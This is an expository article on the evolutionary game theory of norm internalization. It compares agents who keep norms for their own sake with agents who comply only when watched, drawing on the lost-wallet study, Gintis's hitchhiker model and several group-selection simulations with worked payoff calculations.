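# When selection favors internalized norms over calculated compliance

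## Two ways of keeping a norm, and how selection compares them

Norm internalization is the process by which an agent comes to value keeping a norm for its own sake, so that it keeps the norm even when it would gain by breaking it. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when the success of each depends on what the others do. Internalizers are a puzzle for this theory because an agent that keeps norms only when doing so benefits it would seem to do as well as an internalizer in most situations, and better whenever nobody is watching.

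An experiment with lost wallets illustrates the difference. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), turned in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to an employee at a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, said they had found it on the street and were in a hurry, and left no contact details. The wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held money. Employees wrote to the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. When the researchers asked 299 people to predict the American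 rates, the average guess fell from 73% for a wallet without money to 55% for one with $94.15.

Alone at the counter with no camera overhead, an employee who has internalized the norm against keeping other people's property still writes the email, because they would consider keeping the money theft. An employee who practices *calculated compliance* keeps a norm only when they judge, case by case, that breaking it would leave them worse off than keeping it. This employee looks around for cameras and colleagues, finds none, and pockets the cash. The *default with override* lies between the two. An employee of this kind starts on the email out of habit, but keeps the money if they stop to think and see that it is safe. All three would write the same email if there were a camera above the counter.

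The experiment is evidence against pure calculation, although it cannot sort the employees into these types. Employees had more to gain from keeping wallets with more money, yet they reported those wallets more often. Fear of getting caught did not seem to drive the increase, since the presence of other people, security cameras and differences in state lost-property laws explained no meaningful part of it. In surveys, people said that failing to return a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. However, dealing with lost property may be part of the employees' job, and an email is not enough to tell whether its sender valued honesty or followed a routine. In the 40-country sample, employees sent no email about roughly half of the wallets with money.

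Researchers define internalization differently. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, defines an internal norm as one enforced partly by shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. For Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, a norm is internalized when following it becomes an end in itself. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, define internalizers by their behavior. An internalizer follows the majority of its group even at the expense of its own fitness, so in a group of defectors it learns to defect. A 2023 review, *How we learn social norms*, also counts as internalized a norm that a person stores as a default option for uncertain situations. That is closer to the default with override, which should be kept separate from internalization because people may abandon a default in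 exactly the situations where they would keep to an internalized value.

### The games and the arithmetic of selection

Selection acts on motives only through what agents do and earn. *Fitness* is the payoff that determines how fast a strategy spreads, by reproduction or by imitation. It usually depends on the rest of the population. In Ronald Fisher's classic account of the sex ratio, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the rarer sex has higher fitness until the numbers are equal.

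The standard model of the temptation to break a norm is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, without knowing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. A cooperator pays a cost c and gives the partner a benefit b; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. In a *one-shot* game the choice has no later consequences for either player. In a *repeated* game it does, because the partner can respond. Write p for the share of interactions that have later consequences. With b = 4 and c = 1, a player earns:

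| Player's choice | One-shot, partner cooperates | One-shot, partner defects | Repeated, partner cooperates | Repeated, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the repeated columns is the payoff from a whole relationship, assuming that a cooperator soon stops helping a partner who defects, so defection ends the exchange and earns a negligible amount. The model in *Assortativity in cognition* (2023) has the same structure but adds c to every payoff, which doesn't change the differences between them. Defection earns exactly 1 more than cooperation in the one-shot game, whatever the partner does, but in the repeated game cooperation earns 3 more against a cooperator and the same against a defector.

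The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, converts such payoffs into a rate of spread. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population that pairs up at random, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The share of cooperators, x, grows when they earn more than defectors and shrinks when they earn less. In the one-shot game, cooperators earn f_C = 3x − (1 − x) and defectors earn f_D = 4x. The difference is −1 at every value of x, so cooperators die out. In the repeated game the difference is 3x, so cooperators take over whenever their starting share is above zero.

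Most lives contain both kinds of encounter. Suppose that half of all interactions are repeated (p = 0.5) and that players cannot tell which kind they are in. On average, a player who always cooperates earns 3 against another cooperator and −0.5 against a defector. A player who always defects earns 2 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. Each strategy is now a *strict Nash equilibrium*: it does better against itself than the alternative does against it, so a rare mutant cannot invade. (The better-known *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1972, is a slightly weaker idea. It allows a mutant to tie against the established strategy, provided that the established strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.)

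When both strategies are strict equilibria, the population's starting mix determines which one takes over. The *risk-dominant* strategy is the one that earns more in a population split evenly between the two. Here cooperators would average 1.25 and defectors 1, so cooperation is risk-dominant. Under the replicator equation, it spreads to the whole population from any starting share above one third. With these payoffs, cooperation is a strict equilibrium when p exceeds 0.25 and risk-dominant when p exceeds 0.4.

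### Why the calculator does not always win

So far, no player could tell the two games apart. A calculator can, instantly and without mistakes, so it cooperates in repeated games and defects in one-shot games. At p = 0.5, a calculator averages 3.5 against an internalizer, who cooperates in both games, while another internalizer would get 3. Against a fellow calculator it averages 1.5, while an internalizer would get 1. The calculator's lead is 0.5 in both cases and (1 − p)c in general, whatever the mix of types in the population. The lead shrinks as one-shot games become rarer, but it never reaches zero while any remain. Selection therefore removes the internalizers, leaving a population of calculators who average 1.5, half of what the internalizers averaged among themselves.

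A calculator can copy an internalizer when complying benefits it and defect otherwise, so it is unclear how internalization could ever be the better strategy. Gintis raises the same objection to the model in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) report that theorists expected cooperation in one-shot games to vanish largely for this reason, but that people in anonymous experiments were far more altruistic than predicted.

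So far, the calculator has been assumed to read every situation without effort and never misread one. One way to resolve the problem is to drop both assumptions, as the accounting below does, while changing nothing else. This accounting is much cruder than the published models and isn't taken from any of them.

Let keeping the norm cost c each time. In a share p of cases somebody observes a violation, and the violator loses L, which is larger than c. In the remaining cases a violation has no consequences. The internalizer never checks and pays c every time. The calculator pays k to check each case and misjudges it with probability e. Its costs then depend on what happens:

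- Where consequences follow and the calculator sees that they will, it complies and pays c, like the internalizer.
- Where consequences follow and it misses them, it violates the norm and loses L. It has saved c, so it ends up L − c worse off than the internalizer. This happens in a share p·e of all cases.
- Where nothing would follow and it sees this, it violates the norm and saves c. This happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − e) of cases.
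- Where nothing would follow but it fears otherwise, it complies for no reason and pays c, again like the internalizer.

The internalizer therefore does better when

k + p·e·(L − c) > (1 − p)(1 − e)c

The left side is the loss from calculating, through effort and mistakes, and the right side is the gain. Suppose p = 0.9, c = 1, L = 10 and k = 0.02. Then nine cases in ten have consequences, the loss from a detected violation is ten times the loss from complying, and checking takes almost no effort.

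| Error rate e | Cost of calculating | Gain from calculating | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.095 | Internalizer |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.099 | Internalizer, barely |
| 0.005 | 0.0605 | 0.0995 | Calculator |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Calculator |

The internalizer wins easily when the calculator makes one mistake in twenty, but the calculator wins when it makes only one in two hundred. The break-even point is just under one in a hundred. The change comes almost entirely from the expected loss from misjudged cases, which falls from 0.405 in the first row to 0.0405 in the third, while the gain from calculating hardly changes. So calculating can become the better strategy for an agent just because it gets better at telling whether anyone will find out, with no change in its surroundings.

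The outcome also depends on what share of cases have consequences. At an error rate of 0.05, internalization wins if more than about two thirds of them do, but at 0.005 the share has to exceed about 94%. Heavier penalties also help the internalizer. At the lower error rate, raising L from 10 to 19 is enough to reverse the result. Setting L = 10 assumes that other people hear about the defection. If the only penalty is losing one partner, that value is high and favors internalization. In the payoff table above, a defector in a repeated game forgoes the benefit b, so L would be 4, and the break-even error rate would rise to almost 3%.

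Parts of this reasoning appear in earlier work. A review, *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, notes that internalization spares people the effort of weighing up each norm but leaves them less flexible, which is the trade-off between k and the right-hand side. The error term resembles the reliability condition in economics. As Living Economics summarizes it, agents who cannot judge reliably when an exception applies should keep to a limited repertoire, even though it excludes actions that would help them in rare situations. The more uncertain they are, the more limited and predictable their behavior should be.

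If the default with override checks a random fraction of cases, its average payoff lies on a straight line between those of the internalizer and the calculator, so it can never beat the better of the two. It can do so only if it can choose to think in cases where thinking takes little effort or the answer is clear. Here k and e are fixed, so it can't gain an advantage this way.

Using a single error rate also makes the calculator perform worse than it could. Losing L is far worse than losing c by complying unnecessarily, so a sensible calculator would comply whenever it was in doubt. Delton and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain cooperation in encounters that look one-shot. A calculator so cautious that it always complied would differ from the internalizer only in losing k on every decision.

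The accounting also leaves out some larger effects. It gives both types the same partners, but if others can see why an agent complies, they may prefer one that would comply unwatched. A calculator then loses the benefit of cooperation before it can cheat anyone. The accounting also compares individuals within one population, although whole groups may compete. In the example above, a group of internalizers earned twice as much per head as a group of calculators. If richer groups grow or displace poorer ones, that difference can offset what each internalizer loses within its own group. Groups also differ in how hard they punish free riders, which the accounting takes as given in p and L.

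The last omission is that the calculator's goals may differ from what selection rewards. The accounting assumes that they match, but Gintis doubts that they do in any animal, because evolution gives agents goals that track fitness only roughly, and less well when their surroundings change quickly. An agent may therefore calculate without error and still pass up a norm that would have increased its fitness. On this view, non-internalizers fail to copy internalizers "not because they cannot, but because they do not want to".

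## Gintis's model of a general capacity to internalize norms

Gintis proposes that people inherit a general capacity to internalize norms and then absorb much of what their society teaches. Many of those norms, such as cleanliness, steady work and planning ahead, benefit the people who follow them. Others, such as honesty and bravery, may do those people more harm than good. If the benefits of the useful norms outweigh the drawbacks of having the capacity, individually harmful norms can "hitchhike" on it.

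The idea comes from the computer scientist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who outlined it in a 1983 book and then gave it a mathematical form. Simon (1990), in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, starts from the observation that people learn a great deal from others without checking it. Most people, for example, avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one. Simon calls this readiness to accept instruction *docility*. Suppose docile people have d more children on average than people who ignore instruction, but also learn altruistic behavior that reduces their average by c. Everyone benefits equally from the altruism, so the docile are ahead by d − c. Altruists therefore multiply as long as c is less than d.

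Simon compares c to a tax. Docile people cannot avoid it because they can't reliably tell which of the things they learn are bad for them, and checking everything would use up much of the benefit of docility. He concedes that the mechanism would weaken if people could make that distinction perfectly or fake good behavior without being detected. The mechanism also depends on good teaching. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a review of the argument, identifies the assumption that social organizations know better than individuals as critical.

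Docility alone is not internalization, since people who follow a norm only because they haven't noticed that it puts them at a disadvantage might drop it once they do. Simon adds guilt and shame, which keep people following a norm even when they know about the disadvantage. Gintis makes this kind of motivation central to the model, in which learning a norm changes what people want.

### How a useful norm pays for the capacity

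In Gintis's model, an allele (one variant of a gene) gives its carriers the capacity to internalize norms. A single copy is enough. The capacity takes up physical and mental resources, so it multiplies fitness by 1 − u. A useful norm, C, multiplies fitness by 1 + t, but only carriers can keep it. With the values that Gintis uses in his simulation, t = 0.3 and u = 0.05, the three possible kinds of people have these fitnesses:

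| Carries the allele | Keeps C | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1 + t)(1 − u) | 1.235 |
| Yes | No | 1 − u | 0.95 |
| No | No | 1 | 1 |

Children inherit the allele by ordinary genetic rules. A child who carries it always learns C if both parents keep C, and half the time if only one does. Carriers who don't learn C at home may still learn it from the wider society, through schools, rituals, gossip or ostracism. The chance of this is γ times the share of the population that keeps C. Non-carriers can't learn C from their parents or from society.

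When everyone carries the allele and keeps C, nobody else can gain a foothold. Non-carriers have a fitness of 1 against 1.235. Carriers who somehow fail to learn C do even worse, and society wins back a share γ of those of their children who don't learn it at home. With γ = 0.3, each generation of them is (1 − γ)/(1 + t) times the size of the last, or about 54%. (A single copy of the other allele has no effect on fitness, so selection removes it only slowly. This leaves a gap in the mathematical proof of stability, but Gintis's simulations turned up no exception.)

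The state in which nobody can internalize is usually stable as well. A rare norm-keeper, with one copy of the allele, almost always has children with a non-carrier. Each child has a one-half chance of inheriting the allele and, if it does, a one-half chance of learning C. Since two children per couple keep a population constant, the norm-keeper leaves 2 × ¼ × (1 + t)(1 − u) norm-keeping children on average. C can spread unaided only if this number is more than one, which requires (1 + t)(1 − u) to exceed 2. When the product is 1.235, the average is only 0.62 children, so C soon disappears. The allele then disappears too, because without the norm it only lowers fitness. Social pressure doesn't help while norm-keepers are rare, since there is hardly anyone to exert it.

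There are several ways out. The capacity might be useful for something else, in which case u is negative and the allele spreads by itself. Parents who keep C might be better at passing on their ways than parents who don't. Or internalizers might tend to have children with one another, which keeps the allele and the norm together. Let z be the share of people who mate with their own type while the rest mate at random, and let β be the chance that a child who carries the allele learns C from a couple in which only one parent keeps it. Following the inheritance rules through, rare norm-keepers increase if

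(1 + t)(1 − u)[z + (1 − z)β] > 1

With β = ½, this is Gintis's condition for assortative mating, except that the printed version has an extra factor of z. That factor looks like a misprint, because with it the formula does not give the random-mating result when z is zero.

| Mating with own type (z) | Chance of learning C from a mixed couple (β) | Growth of rare norm-keepers per generation |
|---|---|---|
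| 0 | 0.5 | × 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | × 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | × 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.9 | × 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | × 1.01 |

Assortative mating alone would have to exceed 62%, and β alone would have to exceed 81%. Both thresholds are high for a trait that has only just appeared. Gintis considers some combination of the two plausible but offers no measurements of either.

### Adding a costly norm

Gintis then adds an altruistic norm, A, which multiplies the fitness of those who keep it by 1 − s. A passes from parents and society just as C does. With s = 0.05, a person who keeps both norms has a fitness of 1.17, compared with 1.235 for someone who keeps only C and 1 for someone who cannot internalize norms at all. The benefit of C therefore still outweighs the total loss of fitness.

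In a population where everyone keeps both C and A, someone who drops only A has 1/(1 − s) times the fitness of the others. But a share γ of the children who would have followed their example adopt A through socialization. The number of people who drop A therefore changes by a factor of (1 − γ)/(1 − s) per generation, and it shrinks whenever s is below γ. With γ = 0.3 and s = 0.05, the factor is 0.74.

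A lot depends on γ, and the model's assumptions about it are favorable. Social pressure pushes people only toward A. As Gintis notes, teaching and shaming other people's children is also itself altruistic, because it takes effort and mostly benefits others. The model therefore partly assumes what it is meant to explain.

People also don't follow their upbringing blindly. They look around and copy those who are doing better. Gintis adds this by letting carriers switch to the norms of a fitter person they meet, at a rate α. When droppers are rare, copying multiplies their number by 1 + α per generation, so A persists only if (1 + α)(1 − γ) is less than 1 − s. Rearranged, this is

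α < (γ − s)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.3 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. A norm that reduces fitness more is much more fragile. At s = 0.2, the limit falls to 0.14.

Copying also makes it harder for A to begin to spread. A population that has only C can resist A once α exceeds (γ − s)/(1 + γ − s), which is 0.2 here. When α is between 0.2 and 0.36, a society that already has the altruistic norm keeps it, but an otherwise identical society without the norm never acquires it.

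Gintis expects copying to be too weak to destroy altruistic norms unless they greatly harm the people who hold them, because people cannot easily tell which norms are altruistic and which are useful to themselves. For instance, people commonly believe that immoral acts cause disease, just as poor hygiene does. Someone who holds both beliefs has no obvious way to discard only the one that works against their interests.

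### Competition between groups

In this model, a society could internalize A even if the norm harmed its members and everyone around them, provided that following it didn't lower the individual's fitness too much. To explain why norms that lower individual fitness mostly help the group, Gintis simulated 256 groups that started with 100 members each. Every group had its own version of A, whose effect on the members' fitness, if they all followed it, ranged from −1 to +1. Groups also differed at random in γ, α, s and z. In each round, about 5% of each group moved to a neighboring group and dropped A on arrival. When a group died out or became very small, a copy of another group replaced it.

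The simulations always settled down within 100 rounds. By then, more than 85% of the population held an altruistic norm, up from 10% at the start. No harmful norm survived, and the average benefit of the surviving norms was above 0.9, close to the maximum. Average γ rose from 30% to at least 45%, while average α fell from 25% to 9%. Groups that could not internalize norms vanished quickly, except when more than 20% of members moved each round and dropped A when they moved. Altruists spread and harmful norms disappeared because successful groups grew faster. The replacement of failed groups accounted only for the changes in γ and α.

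These results explain less than they seem to about how internalization began. In each group, 26 of the 100 members carried the allele from the start, so the simulation skips the stage at which the capacity is rare and likely to die out. This may be why an average z of 12.5% was enough, when a rare allele needs 62%. The benefits were also very large. A norm could nearly double everyone's fitness, while those who kept it lost at most 10% of theirs.

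In a later version by Samuel Bowles and Gintis, conditions are less favorable to altruists. According to the teaching notes *Socialization*, only 5% of people carry the allele at the start, altruists bear the burden of the institutions that teach the norm, and a group of only altruists is just about 5% fitter than a group with none. Groups also fight, and the losers copy the winners. The population ends up with either no altruists or 50% to 75%, and it always reaches the high level if at least 2% follow the norm at the start. The argument therefore doesn't need the enormous benefits of the 2003 simulation, although this version relies more on conflict between groups.

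### What if people pursue their own interests well?

The fitness table gives non-carriers none of the benefit of C. But a calculator who saw that cleanliness raises fitness would keep clean, and would have a fitness of 1.3 because they would avoid the fitness loss that comes with the capacity to internalize. Gintis answers that people's goals don't always match what raises their fitness. Non-internalizers stay dirty, however well they reason, because being clean doesn't appeal to them. Genetic evolution corrects such goals slowly when culture keeps changing living conditions, but internalization lets a society correct them much faster.

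The reply can be put to the test by letting non-carriers get part of the benefit. Suppose that by following their own interests they obtain a share m of what C is worth, so that their fitness is 1 + mt. Gintis's table sets m to zero. Internalizers who keep only C stay ahead as long as

(1 + t)(1 − u) > 1 + mt

With t = 0.3 and u = 0.05, that means m must be below 78%. If the internalizers also keep A, which reduces their fitness by a fraction s = 0.05, the limit drops to 58%, because calculators get the useful behavior without A. An agent only has to track its own payoff fairly well to beat the internalizer.

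Gintis accepts the extreme case, writing that if human goals were perfectly adapted, "internalization would not be fitness-enhancing". The intermediate cases are more awkward for him. He mentions sociopaths, who often imitate others' empathy and helpfulness while it suits them, and whose m is clearly above zero. He also argues that imitation cannot repair faulty goals, because people copy those who succeed by the copiers' existing goals rather than those with the highest fitness, but in his model of copying, carriers switch to whichever norms give higher fitness.

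More recent work supports the worry. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated agents that weigh material payoff against norms and choose their best response to what others did in the previous round, so an agent that cares only about payoff pursues it competently. They write that in this setting, selection between individuals "always decreases reliance on norm psychology". Caring about norms can still evolve, but only because cooperative groups outcompete others. Norms that encourage punishment are especially effective.

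The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that goals track fitness badly, which Gintis supported in 2003 mainly with a general point about fast cultural change. Gintis (2011), in *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, gives a more concrete case. Children spend years learning to hunt or to recognize and prepare nutritious food, with no immediate reward from these skills. Those who respond to the praise and punishment of their teachers learn more and later leave more descendants. Once people have the brain structures for this, they can use them for moral values too.

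Childhood is a good example because a child's own sense of what is worthwhile is a poor guide to its later success. It is less clear why adults, who can better see how their norms disadvantage them, should keep following all of them. The genetic part of the account is also disputed. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the inherited processes behind norm-following are general ones that serve many functions in many species, while the processes specific to norms are learned from other people. If so, there may be no allele specifically for internalization. This would be less of a problem for Simon's version, since docility is a general readiness to learn.

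### Could people filter out the costly norms?

Even if the benefits of useful norms offset the losses from altruistic ones, a person who could absorb only the useful norms would do best. Gintis asks why a mutation in another gene has not produced such a filter. He answers that A and C are cultural behaviors with no built-in mark that a genetic filter could use to separate them. If one altruistic norm had such a mark, it would die out and unmarked ones would replace it. A working filter would also be complex, so it would need a long series of mutations, each useful in itself, while a single mutation could easily damage it.

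This is a good reply to the idea of a gene that recognizes particular norms, but a much weaker one to the possibility that people simply notice when a norm disadvantages them. Odouard and colleagues point out that many altruistic acts plainly disadvantage the person doing them: joining a group hunt takes time, not stealing means giving up goods, and going to war can mean death. They find it more plausible that people copy others to choose between options they already know something about, so their own model gives internalizers no outside benefit. Morin (2013), in *Why culture evolves without being an inheritance system*, argues that the docility hypothesis, in both Simon's and Gintis's versions, depends on people failing to select and transform what they learn.

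Gintis's model contains a filter of sorts, the copying rate α. Carriers who switch to the norms of fitter people drop A but keep C, and the altruistic norm can survive this copying up to the limit of 0.36. In the simulation, α fell to 9%, which seems to suggest that evolution weakens the filter. But Gintis gave every member of a group the same α, so no individual could have a higher α than their neighbors, even though he observes that a higher α helps individuals and hurts their groups. The simulation therefore cannot test the objection's prediction that a more discerning individual would appear and spread within a group.

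Kido and Takezawa found something similar for conformity, the tendency to do what most others do. When conformity began near zero and selection could favor it only for its effects on cooperation, it stayed very low. When they instead assumed that it had already evolved because it was useful elsewhere, it could sustain cooperative societies. This is close to hitchhiking and has the same weakness, because people who conformed only where it benefited them would do better still.

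Filtering should be hardest where a costly act closely resembles a useful one. Gintis suggests that honesty is relatively easy to internalize for this reason. Telling the truth usually benefits the teller, so people who do it out of prudence can easily come to treat it as a matter of right and wrong. By contrast, Gintis observes that no society has lasted long with incentives based on the norm of giving according to one's ability and taking according to one's needs. He suggests that people who break this norm gain too much for others not to copy them.

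## Internalization when free riders are punished and when many go unseen

In Gintis's model, people who can internalize norms keep an advantage because some of the norms they learn are useful to them. Later modelers removed this side benefit and instead gave people a reason to comply by having free riders lose out when others notice them. Gavrilets and Richerson assumed that group members can punish every free rider, and in their simulations agents typically came to internalize the norm to some degree. Odouard and colleagues assumed that about half of all actions go unseen, and that people know how likely they are to be caught. In their simulations, internalizers never became a majority, but they made everyone else more cooperative.

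### Norms as part of what agents want

The agents in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* choose whatever gives them the highest utility, a number that combines material payoff with the satisfaction of following a norm. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, give the function for a norm of cooperating:

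U = (1 − η)M + ηvx

M is the material payoff the agent expects, and x is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The value v measures how strongly the norm favors cooperation and is the same for everyone. The weight η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. Each agent inherits its weight, apart from random mutations, and keeps it for life.

An agent with η = 0 considers only its payoff and is "undersocialized" in Gavrilets and Richerson's terms. An "oversocialized" agent with η = 1 follows the norm no matter how much it loses. Agents in between cooperate only as long as they lose less than ηv/(1 − η) by doing so. With v = 1, this limit is about 0.05 units of payoff for an agent with η = 0.05, about 0.43 units for one with η = 0.3, and nine units for one with η = 0.9. Most evolved agents were of this intermediate kind.

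Satisfaction doesn't count toward reproduction, so an agent that contributes while its neighbors free-ride may have the higher utility but still leaves fewer offspring.

Gavrilets and Richerson simulated two kinds of collective task. In one, a group works against nature, for example by hunting or defending itself against predators. In the other, groups compete with each other, for example over territory, so a group's success depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. Internalization evolved in both, according to NIMBioS, Gavrilets's institute at the University of Tennessee.

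Lozano and colleagues use a competitive payoff. If X members of a group cooperate and the average number of cooperators across groups is X̄, each member receives bX/X̄, and cooperators give up c. They set b, c and v to 1. Suppose groups have eight members and half of them cooperate, so that X̄ is 4. One more contribution takes 1 from the contributor and returns 0.25, a net loss of 0.75. An agent needs a weight of at least 0.43 to accept that loss, but no agent starts the simulations with a weight above 0.05.

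### What punishment changes

In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, agents choose whether to cooperate and whether to punish free riders, so a norm can attach a value to each choice. They found that internalization evolves much more easily, and affects behavior much more, when the norm promotes punishing free riders. Norms that promoted only participation were not effective.

Kido and Takezawa rebuilt this model and tested 121 combinations of the two values, compared with nine in the original. Their population had 500 groups of 16. Each generation went through 40 rounds of collective action, and in every round agents had a one-in-four chance of reconsidering their choices. Punishers harmed all defectors in their group but lost some payoff themselves. Groups then reproduced in proportion to how much their members had cooperated, and individuals within them reproduced according to their payoffs.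 Finally, half of each group moved to other groups.

Internalization can take hold in this model as follows:

1. At first, weights are too small to change anyone's decisions. They therefore make no difference to payoffs and can drift upward by chance.
2. Some agents acquire a weight high enough to make them punish. Where there are enough punishers, defecting pays less than cooperating, so even agents that care only about payoff start to cooperate. In Kido and Takezawa's simulations, most members of a group cooperated once more than half of them punished.
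3. Cooperative groups leave more descendant groups, which makes up for what the punishers lose to their own neighbors.
4. As more agents comply, there are fewer defectors to punish. Odouard and colleagues see this saving as part of the reason that internalizers succeeded in Gavrilets and Richerson's model.

In one typical run, the average weight climbed until about the 1,200th generation. Groups then began to differ sharply in how much they cooperated, and by the 1,250th generation cooperation had risen steeply across the population. The groups remained genetically similar throughout, as expected when half the members move every generation. Their behavior differed because a few more punishers could turn a group of free riders into cooperators.

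A norm that promotes only cooperation has no such effect on members who have not internalized it. Suppose that nine members of a group of 16 have internalized a norm of cooperating, and the other seven care only about payoff. The seven keep free riding, so the group has nine cooperators. If the nine also punish free riders and the seven comply to avoid the penalty, all 16 cooperate. Since groups reproduce in proportion to cooperation, the group with punishment is 78% more likely to be copied than the one without.

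Valuing cooperation too highly can prevent it. Cooperation evolved reliably when the norm gave both cooperating and punishing a value of 0.5. When Kido and Takezawa raised the value of cooperating to 1 and left punishing at 0.5, only about 3% of agents cooperated. They suggest that free riders exploit agents who internalize the cooperative norm.

The utility function offers a more detailed explanation. Suppose that an agent loses 0.5 by cooperating and 0.3 by punishing (these numbers are only for illustration). The weight it needs for each is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the norm's value:

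| Value of cooperating | Value of punishing | Weight needed to cooperate | Weight needed to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

With equal values, agents whose weights drift upward begin to punish before they are willing to cooperate at a loss. With the higher value on cooperation, they begin to contribute while nobody is punishing free riders. They then do worse than their neighbors, so selection pushes the weights back down before punishment starts.

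Where internalization did evolve, the average weight was between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80% of agents cooperated, and between 30% and 50% punished. The average is somewhat misleading, because Kido and Takezawa found that populations divided into "vigilantes", who had strongly internalized the norm of punishing, and selfish agents, who cooperated to avoid punishment. Gavrilets and Richerson, by contrast, report that intermediate weights were usually the most common and extreme ones rare. Either way, much of the cooperation comes from agents that are calculating correctly and would defect if the punishers left.

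These results don't depend on internalizers saving effort by thinking less, because fitness in Kido and Takezawa's model depends only on payoffs. Lozano and colleagues include a cost of optimizing, 0.1(1 − η), and a cost of internalizing, 0.1η, but these always add up to 0.1, so they give no one an advantage.

### Internalization and enforcement

Punishment requires people who are willing to carry it out. In *The whip and the Bible*, Dutta et al. (2021) consider groups that can spend resources to turn some members into "acolytes", who have internalized the group's norm. Acolytes monitor others honestly even at a small personal loss. The group can then base punishments on their reports to make everyone else comply. Internalization therefore makes the most difference where it is hard to motivate monitors in other ways. The vigilantes in Kido and Takezawa's simulations play a similar role, but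 they arise through selection, and nobody decides how many there should be.

Peer punishment is not always necessary, however. In Lozano and colleagues' model, nobody punishes free riders, and the norm promotes only cooperation. After each round of collective work, group members fight in pairs over what they received. The winner takes the loser's share and rises in rank, while the loser falls. The higher-ranked agent wins 90% of the time.

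When ranks could spread without limit, a stable hierarchy formed. About half the agents cooperated, mostly low-ranking ones, while high-ranking agents free-rode and took their shares. There was hardly any internalization because, Lozano and colleagues explain, low-ranking agents have to cooperate to receive anything.

The model's equations suggest another reason. Agents discount material payoffs that they expect to lose in a fight, multiplying them by 1/(1 + e^(−r/2)), where r is their rank score. At a score of −10, this factor is less than 1%. A loss of 0.75 then counts as only 0.005, so an agent that cares very little about the norm, giving it a weight of about 0.005, will still cooperate. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that agents have deeply internalized the norm.

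When Lozano and colleagues limited differences in rank, agents changed rank more often. Significant internalization then evolved and supported widespread cooperation. So a norm of cooperating can take hold without punishers if institutions keep the strong from taking everything.

### When half of all actions go unseen

Odouard and colleagues made enforcement much less reliable. Their agents also choose whether to give up c to produce a benefit b for their group. In every round, each agent has its own chance q of being observed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so others see half of all actions on average. The group punishes the defectors it catches by dividing the benefits among everyone else, and the punishers lose nothing by doing this.

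Agents know their own q before they decide. They also know B, the share that members received in the previous round. An agent cooperates when

qB ≥ (1 − w)c

where w is its willingness to cooperate. At w = 0, the agent is a pure calculator and compares the share it might lose with the cost of cooperating. At w = 1, it cooperates even if nobody can see it. An agent with a strongly negative w always defects. Every agent also makes occasional mistakes, which produce cooperation of about 5% even in a population of defectors.

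Agents differ in how w changes over their lives. An internalizer's w moves gradually toward 1 while most of its group cooperates and toward 0 otherwise. Selfish learners change w in whichever direction gives them the higher payoff. Static agents keep the same w. An internalizer surrounded by defectors therefore turns into a calculator and stops losing payoff to a norm that nobody else follows.

Only 2% of agents were internalizers at the start. The rest were selfish learners and static agents with w drawn at random between −1 and 1. Static agents with w far from zero soon died out, leaving a population of near-calculators. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues also ran the simulation with 2% unconditional cooperators in place of the internalizers.

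The model has two versions, to check that the results don't depend on the details of group competition. The abstract version has 60 groups of 35 agents. Pairs of groups sometimes fight, about once in four lifetimes, and the group with the higher average fitness is more likely to win. The naturalistic version begins with ten groups of 20 on a ten-by-ten grid. Groups never fight, but members of crowded groups forage on neighboring squares and can found new groups there, which then compete for food with those already present. In both versions, the main analysis assumes that about half of all agents die in a group other than the one they were born in.

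### How a tenth of the population changes the rest

The average share of internalizers in the population ranged from almost zero to about a third. They raised cooperation most when their share was about 10%, and even then most of the increase came from other agents.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. It is not taken from the paper and leaves out mistakes, learning and competition between groups. Consider a large group with c = 1 in which a fraction N are internalizers who always cooperate and the rest are calculators. Calculators defect whenever their chance of being seen is below some threshold t. Their chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they defect in a share t of their decisions, and a share t²/2 of their decisions are defections that others see. Each member who has not been caught therefore receives

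B = b[1 − (1 − N)t] / [1 − (1 − N)t²/2]

A calculator is indifferent when tB = 1. Solving the two equations together gives the highest level of cooperation that calculators can sustain:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Calculators' cooperation without internalizers | Calculators' cooperation with 10% internalizers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.25 | 0% | 51% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 57% |
| 4.0 | 63% | 66% |

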